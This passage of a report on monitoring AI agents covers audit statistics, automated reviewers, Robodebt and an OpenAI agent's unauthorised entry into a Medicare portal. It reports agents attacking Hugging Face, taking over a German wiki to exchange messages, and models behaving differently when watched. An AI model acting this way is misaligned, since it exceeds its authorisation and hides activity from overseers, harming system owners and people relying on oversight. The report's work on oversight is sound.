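with *t* in days. The score is 0.55 after 30 days and 0.17 after 90. The 0.02 is a judgement about how quickly fraud changes, and a hospital would need its own figure. But a warning that nobody has confirmed an outcome for two months would be useful even if every other monitor was calm.

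### Outcomes that arrive early

Proxy outcomes can reveal some changes that input monitors miss, because they contain information about what happened to patients. Two examples are the blood result on day 2 and the small share of mistakes that are discovered quickly.

If one in ten misplaced patients has usually come to the emergency department within two weeks, the hospital should expect about 24 such patients a month. A month with 48 would suggest that the agent's error rate had doubled, but the increase could also be due to a heatwave that made frail patients ill or a new leaflet that told people to seek help sooner. Complaints and overruled decisions are harder to interpret because they also depend on staffing and policy. Like any proxy, these signs can improve while the final outcome gets worse.

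### Auditing a random sample

An expert who reviews a random sample of decisions can detect concept drift without waiting for the final outcome, if the records contain signs of the drift. Dolin and colleagues formalise this check as a specification test, in which the hospital assumes that the system meets a required standard and rejects that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong.

Suppose the hospital will accept an error rate of *p*₀ = 2% and wants to know if it has risen to *p*₁ = 4%. It tolerates a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the increase. The number of cases to review is approximately

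*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]² ≈ 390.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A nurse who reviews 50 decisions a week would need eight weeks. In 400 decisions she should find about eight errors if the rate is 2% and 16 if it is 4%, so the hospital could investigate if she found 13 or more. (Because errors come in whole numbers, that cut-off gives a false alarm rate of about 6%.)

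| Error rate the hospital wants to catch | Cases to review | Weeks at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,400 | 28 |
| 4% | 390 | 8 |
| 6% | 116 | Between 2 and 3 |

During the eight weeks it takes to catch a rise to 4%, about 450 extra patients would join the wrong queue. If nurses reviewed 50 decisions a day instead, they would finish the 390 reviews in eight days, and only about 64 extra patients would be affected. Each set of 390 reviews costs the same at either speed, but a hospital that kept up the faster pace all year would pay seven times as much.

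The audit takes longer if the nurse cannot recognise every error. If she can recognise only three-quarters of them, she has to distinguish a recognised-error rate of 1.5% from one of 3%, which takes about 525 cases.

An average can also hide a serious problem in one group. Suppose patients over 80 make up a tenth of referrals. If the error rate for them rose from 2% to 11% and the rate for everyone else fell from 2% to 1%, the overall rate would still be 2%. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend also testing whether errors have become concentrated among particular kinds of patient. Such tests need more reviewed cases, because each group has only part of the sample.

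Their paper argues for an approach but reports no trial of it. It covers models that predict diagnoses or risks, but not language models, and assumes that cases within each period are independent. They also suggest testing performance only after finding a change in the data. This would be risky if the hospital checked only the inputs for changes, because in Lafrance and colleagues' simulation it might never have gone on to test performance. Auditing every week is safer, whether or not another monitor has raised an alarm.

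### The cost of looking every week

Managers will not want to wait eight weeks to see the results. But if they apply the 5% test every week to all the cases so far, they have eight opportunities for a false alarm instead of one, which raises the probability of at least one from 5% to roughly 15%. If they continued indefinitely, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

Running many monitors at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital with 20 independent monitors, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, would have at least one false alarm in 64% of weeks, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

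Sequential tests allow people to check the results as often as they like. One version keeps a running score that compares how well a 4% error rate and a 2% error rate fit the results. The score starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 ≈ 0.98. The hospital investigates when the score reaches 20.

| Week | Errors in 50 decisions | Score at the end of the week |
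|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 28.0 |

The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, which Solozobov recommends as a basis for this kind of monitoring. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*, however often anyone checks it. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%.

The test has no fixed end, so it detects bigger problems sooner. If the error rate rises to 4%, the score takes about 400 cases on average to reach 20, about the same as the fixed audit. If the rate jumps to 10%, the score reaches 20 after about 65 cases, in the second week. Waiting for the full audit would take six more weeks.

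After a year of few errors, the score would be close to zero, and if the agent then got worse, the score could take months to climb back. The hospital can avoid this delay by never letting the score fall below 1, which turns the test into another CUSUM. But the test then loses its lifetime guarantee, and at 50 reviews a week the hospital should expect a false alarm roughly once a year.

### A mortality model during the pandemic

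A model at the University of Pennsylvania's health system shows how a reasonable-looking monitor can miss a failure. The model estimates which cancer patients are likely to die within six months, so that doctors can talk with them early enough about the care they want. A 2022 study led by the oncologist Ravi Parikh found that the model became about seven percentage points worse at identifying the patients who went on to die during the COVID-19 pandemic.

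The model's overall ranking of patients and its calibration did not get markedly worse. A team that watched only those two measures could have concluded that the model was still working well, while doctors received fewer prompts about dying patients. The share of dying patients the model flagged was the measure that matched its purpose, but it takes up to six months to determine.

Fewer patients had laboratory tests during the pandemic, and the researchers thought this might have contributed. If so, a daily count of patients with no recent blood results could have helped. This much simpler monitor would probably have shown the change within days. It could not have shown how many patients the model was missing, but the change would have been a good reason to begin an audit.

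### Can language models do the reviewing?

A person who spent five minutes on each letter would need 33 hours to review the 400 decisions the agent makes in a day. Several participants in NIST's workshop named the cost of thorough monitoring as a barrier, and one asked how human reviewers should work alongside language models acting as judges. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human checks as an open question.

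Evidence from 2026 suggests that language models can do part of the work. In Guo and colleagues' tests on business agents, the best automated reviewer found 89% of errors, with a false alarm rate of 7%. A reviewer that did as well on referrals would flag about 35 decisions a day, seven of them real errors. A nurse could read all 35 in three hours. However, the test figures come from other kinds of work, and the automated reviewer would need the blood results as well as the letters.

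Automated reviewers can also be too generous, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* found with customer conversations. NIST's report also relays researchers' warnings that a model might behave well when it detects monitoring and differently when it doesn't.

It is tempting to treat the share of decisions that the reviewer flags as a measure of the agent's error rate. If *p* is the true error rate, *s* the share of errors the reviewer finds and *a* its false alarm rate, the share it flags is

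*f* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*a*.

With *s* = 89% and *a* = 7%, the reviewer flags 8.6% of decisions when the agent's error rate is 2% and 10.3% when it is 4%. But if a software update raised the reviewer's false alarm rate from 7% to 9%, it would flag 10.6% even if the agent's error rate stayed at 2%. The hospital should therefore keep a set of old referrals with known answers and run the reviewer on them after every update.

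The reviewer is better used to guide which decisions nurses audit. Of the 50 they audit each week, nurses could pick 22 at random from those the reviewer flagged and 28 at random from the rest, then weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all decisions. In theory, this is about as precise as a simple random audit three times the size, so the hospital might notice a rise in the error rate to 4% in about three weeks instead of eight. A poor reviewer would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, because nurses still choose at random within each group.

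The saving is approximate, because a single error among the 28 unflagged decisions has a large effect. Each one represents about 90 decisions that nobody read, compared with 11 for each flagged decision. Nurses may come to resent reading the 28, since they will almost never find anything wrong. But if they stopped, the hospital wouldn't learn about errors that both the agent and the reviewer had missed until the diagnoses arrived 90 days later.

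## Why does evidence of harm fail to reach those who can stop a system?

A nurse who audits 400 of the hospital agent's decisions and finds 16 errors has good evidence that the agent has got worse. She can move those 16 patients to the urgent queue, but she probably can't switch the agent off. Somebody has to take her finding to a manager who can, and the manager has to act on it.

Two Australian cases went wrong at different points on that path. Robodebt, an automated scheme for collecting welfare debts, followed a fixed formula and was not an AI agent. The officials running it had evidence for years that it was unlawful but kept it going. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a government statistics portal without permission, and the news took three months to reach the Prime Minister's office.

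### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia pays many benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the government compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax office records. If the two did not match and the person did not send payslips or other proof, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

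Suppose, with simplified rules, that a benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. Then she loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives 13 × $500 = $6,500. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. The system assumes that she earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, so it puts her entitlement at

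500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $75.

It then demands the other $425 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of $5,525, although she owes nothing. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but people who claim benefits for part of a year often do so because their earnings have changed.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand. By late 2016 the automated system was sending out about that many letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years before. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people at about $1.76 billion. The government had collected about $751 million of that. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither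 fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

### Who knew about the problem?

The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy, and the Department of Human Services ran the scheme.

| Date | Evidence | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Internal legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Social Services | The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention the problem |
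| From late 2016 | Complaints and press reports about false debts | Human Services, ministers and the Ombudsman | Human Services improved its letters and website but kept averaging |
| From March 2017 | Tribunal rulings that averaging could not prove a debt | Human Services | It did not appeal, and went on using averages for other people |
| August 2018 | Draft advice from an outside law firm that the method was unlawful | Social Services | The firm's advice remained a draft |
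| February 2019 | A Federal Court challenge by Madeleine Masterton, who disputed her debt | Human Services | It recalculated her debt as zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide |
| September 2019 | Advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, that the method was unlawful | The government | It stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

Nearly five years passed between the first warning and the end of averaging. The departments could deal with most of the evidence without changing the scheme. Staff recalculated a debt when someone complained with payslips in hand, and cancelled it when someone won at the tribunal. Those responses corrected individual cases, but they also removed the cases that might have forced a decision about everyone else. Masterton's case came closest to a ruling on averaging, and cancelling her debt prevented one. A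 second claimant, Deanna Amato, got a court order in November 2019, after the government had conceded.

Officials also had reasons not to examine the scheme closely. The expected savings were already in the budget. One department handled policy and another ran operations, so each could treat the law as partly the other's responsibility. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but his report didn't resolve whether the scheme was legal, and the Royal Commission later found that the departments had misled his office. The Commission also found that the responsible minister had abused his power by using information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism. This gave people who saw it good reason not to complain.

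### Appeals as feedback

An appeal brings in someone who has evidence that the original decision-maker lacked. That evidence might be a payslip in Robodebt or a blood result at the invented hospital. An appeal can also expose wrong refusals, which an audit of payments misses.

But the number of successful appeals says little about how many decisions were wrong. Let *w* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *a* the chance that a wronged person appeals, and *b* the chance that anybody else does. If the tribunal always gets it right, the share of appeals that succeed is

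*wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*).

Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions and 3,000 are wrong. If 2% of people appeal, whether or not they were wronged, there will be 200 appeals and 60 will succeed. Sixty reversals in 10,000 decisions looks like an error rate of 0.6%, but the true rate is 30%. The success rate of appeals is also 30%, but it matches the error rate only because people who were wronged and people who weren't appeal equally often.

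| Wronged people who appeal | Others who appeal | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 30 | 18% |
| 2% | 2% | 60 | 30% |
| 4% | 2% | 120 | 46% |

The error rate is 30% in every row. A frightening letter can push an office towards the top row, and free legal help can push it towards the bottom one. A falling success rate may therefore mean only that wronged people have stopped appealing. To find the true error rate, an office has to audit a random sample of cases, including those of people who never appealed.

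The reasons for a ruling can matter more than the number of rulings. If a tribunal cancels a debt because a clerk misread a payslip, only one person is affected, but if it decides that averaging cannot prove a debt, the same reasoning applies to every debt based on averaging, even if only one person ever appealed. Terry Carney, the law professor who made five of the 2017 rulings as a tribunal member, found that averaging could not prove a debt. Human Services neither appealed his rulings nor stopped using averaging in response. The tribunal did not normally publish decisions at his level, so other claimants and their lawyers couldn't easily use them. A simple safeguard would be to send every ruling about a method to the official responsible for it and give them a month to either appeal the ruling or stop using the method.

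Appeals can show that an office has departed from a rule, but they are a poor test of the rule itself if the judges read it in the same way as the office. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority demanded a whole year's allowance back from parents who could not prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. A family that received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay all €10,000. Parents appealed, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law required full repayment. Anyone who judged the system by its record in court would have thought it was working well. *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), the report of a parliamentary inquiry in December 2020, blamed the administrative courts as well as officials, ministers and parliament.

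### Putting complaints together

Most people who have been wronged never reach a tribunal. They phone, write or complain to whoever is easiest to reach, so each recipient has only a little of the evidence.

Suppose a hospital normally gets 12 complaints a quarter from seriously ill patients about long waits, three at each of four desks: the booking office, the clinic, the emergency department and the family doctors' liaison line. The agent's error rate then doubles, and complaints double to six at each desk. If complaints arrive at random, a desk that averages three will get six or more by chance in about one quarter out of 12, so the staff there have little reason to worry. But a hospital that averages 12 will get 24 or more by chance in only about one quarter out of 700, so someone who added up the complaints from all four desks would have strong evidence of a problem.

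Adding up the complaints requires a shared category, such as "should have been urgent", and the referral number that links each complaint to the agent's decision. Whoever counts them also needs a way to reach the manager who can suspend the agent. Otherwise the hospital will keep recording complaints while the agent continues to misplace 16 patients a day.

### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI case involved far less harm than Robodebt, and there are much better records of who knew what. In late November 2026 the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, run by the agency Services Australia.

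| Australian date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters Medicare's statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff see the email during a daily check of the mailbox | 84 |
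| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told, nine days after the email | 92 |

(American accounts date the breach to 18 June because of the time difference.)

OpenAI says this was an experimental model, meant only for internal use and running without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company had asked it a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, which it was supposed to answer from published statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of it.

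The 92 days include three delays. Detection took up to 54 days, notification another 29, and escalation inside the government nine more. The delays have different causes, so a remedy for one may not shorten the others.

OpenAI found the June breach by searching its earlier training and evaluation runs, not by monitoring the model as it worked. It began looking through billions of runs for similar incidents after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Without that attack, the June breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The search was still incomplete when OpenAI first apologised. The company later added a state parks service to its list of affected Australian sites, as TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports.

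The 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew which agency to warn. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since promised to notify affected organisations immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

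Kwon's remark suggests that OpenAI held the notice back while it investigated, but the notice was still inaccurate. The email said the company had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the public statement 18 days later listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have decided not to change its passwords.

### What happened to the email

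OpenAI had better ways to reach the Australian government than a public mailbox. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister in early September, about a week before the company gave formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That article is a news rewrite produced partly with AI.

The wording may also have slowed the response. The email to Services Australia mentioned a "security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". A mailbox for public tips presumably gets many messages about vulnerabilities, most of them describing weaknesses that somebody could use, but an AI system had already used this one three months earlier. Stating this plainly in the subject line would have given whoever opened the email a reason to call someone that afternoon.

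Services Australia investigated for four days, including a weekend, before it reported the breach to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency. Checking the claim first was reasonable, but Services Australia could have told the Directorate about it while it checked. Two years earlier, the Australian National Audit Office had examined how Services Australia managed cyber incidents and rated its arrangements only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. Services Australia had agreed to all 10 recommendations addressed to it.

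Named contacts would have helped both OpenAI and Services Australia. OpenAI needed the phone number of someone at Services Australia who answered on weekends, and Services Australia needed to know which office to tell next and how soon. Contact lists go out of date when people change jobs, so organisations have to test them. The hospital could send a practice warning once a quarter and time how long it takes to reach the manager who can stop the agent.

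### The government's review

The government ordered a rapid review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* asked the review to consider thresholds and pathways for reporting, escalation within government, and what AI companies should have to disclose. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the review's findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. So the public does not know why the reviewers think the email took nine days to reach his office.

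Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the third recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that can fine companies for failing to notify it rapidly, but it has not announced a deadline for notices. For now, reporting is left to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

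### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers detection and notification in separate articles. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

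The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

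Neither article has much practical force yet. Amendments have postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 73 would not have covered the Medicare breach, which happened outside the EU, involved an unreleased research model and, as far as is known, caused no serious harm. Had it applied, its normal 15-day limit, counted from 12 August, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because it starts only when a company notices an incident. Without a duty to monitor, a reporting deadline would reward companies for not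 looking for incidents, so Article 73 depends heavily on the monitoring duty in Article 72.

The causal link is hard to establish in slow processes. When the woman's specialist finds her tumour, he sees a late diagnosis, which is common even in hospitals without AI. Unless somebody connects the diagnosis to the agent's decision on day 0, the provider may never become aware of an incident, and the 15-day period never starts.

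Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty under the Act to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI has filed such a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the European Commission confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly enough.

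### What medical devices show about mandatory reporting

The United States has required manufacturers to report harm from medical devices since 1984. They must now report within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause or contribute to one if the malfunction recurred. If they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, they must report within five working days. Hospitals must report deaths to the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days.

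In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. Hospitals had no duty to report problems until Congress imposed one in 1990, so the figure is a poor estimate of under-reporting today. The finding still shows that even serious problems can go unreported.

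Manufacturers have deadlines for reporting, but many of their reports still arrive late. In a 2025 BMJ study, Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturer reports filed between 2019 and 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days of the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event, and about 9% took more than six months. The study covers only events that manufacturers eventually reported.

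An agent's mistake is harder to notice than a stopped infusion pump, which a nurse can usually see, and whoever discovers the harm may work for an organisation that doesn't know an agent was involved. Agents' mistakes could therefore easily be reported less often than pump failures. Changes in the number of reports will also be hard to interpret, because a news story about a faulty agent may double the reports even if the number of errors stays the same.

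### Would fast mandatory notice do more good than harm?

The main argument for telling the affected organisation is that it can often limit the damage if it hears while the harm can still be reversed. In August, Services Australia could have closed the weakness, changed its passwords and looked for other intruders.

False alarms are a problem, especially when software does the searching. If an automated search wrongly flags one run in a million, a billion runs will produce 1,000 false alarms. Forwarding them all would make the genuine cases hard to find. Somebody has to check each flag before the company contacts anyone, but this should take hours or days and does not require reconstructing everything the agent did.

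How sure the company should be before sending a notice depends on how much work a false alarm wastes and how much a genuine warning saves. If a false alarm wastes 20 hours of the recipient's time and a genuine warning saves 400, a notice is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is genuine exceeds 20/420, or about 5%. The company neither loses nor saves those hours itself, so it may use a very different threshold.

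Reporting harm quickly may not help if the team receiving the reports is overloaded. Suppose a government security team can check 10 notices a week and 12 arrive. After a year 104 will be waiting, more than ten weeks' work, so a company might send its notice within three days and get no reply for over two months. Britain had a somewhat similar problem after the EU's data protection law introduced a 72-hour deadline in May 2018. That September James Dipple-Johnstone, the deputy information commissioner, said his office was taking about 500 calls a week about data breaches and that roughly a third turned out not to need reporting. The usual solution is to sort notices by urgency. If only one of the 12 weekly notices describes an actual intrusion and the team always reads that one first, the backlog does little harm.

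Legal exposure may be the most serious objection, because it affects what companies choose to write down. The Australian review recommends exploring a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A company at risk of prosecution will want its lawyers to approve every sentence of a notice, and may prefer that engineers not search old runs. The review also recommends considering protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing Australian rules that restrict how agencies use information about cyber incidents.

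Aviation has long used this approach. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others. The US aviation regulator generally does not fine or suspend a pilot over an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI companies could bar regulators from using a promptly sent notice as evidence against the sender, but still let them punish the harm if they can prove it from other evidence. If the rule protected companies from punishment for everything mentioned in a notice, they could gain immunity for a harm just by reporting it.

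A two-step reporting duty would avoid most of the harm and keep most of the benefit. Once a person at the company has confirmed that an agent probably entered someone else's system or injured someone, the company would have perhaps three days to send a short notice with the date, the system affected, what is known so far, and an engineer's name and telephone number. A full report would follow within a month. OpenAI's notice would then have reached Services Australia around 15 August, and the mistake about credentials would have been a preliminary finding that could be corrected later. Near misses could go to the regulator in a monthly batch, since nobody has to act on them the same day.

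Incident databases can use those batches to warn other organisations. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, released a common framework for reporting AI incidents in early 2025. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the framework supports both mandatory and voluntary reports through the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The monitor has drawn mainly on news stories, so it would have missed the Medicare breach until the government announced it in late September. A database that received reports directly could have picked up the breach sooner. It might also help other organisations detect problems sooner, just as the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search its own records.

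The departments that received evidence of Robodebt's harm were the ones running the scheme, so getting it to them quickly would not have stopped the scheme. Someone outside those departments needed the evidence and the power to act on it. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body to monitor them, and a Senate committee repeated the call in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* on adopting AI. The body's powers will matter as much as its access to evidence. In 2017 the Ombudsman could recommend changes to Robodebt but could not order the government to stop sending letters.
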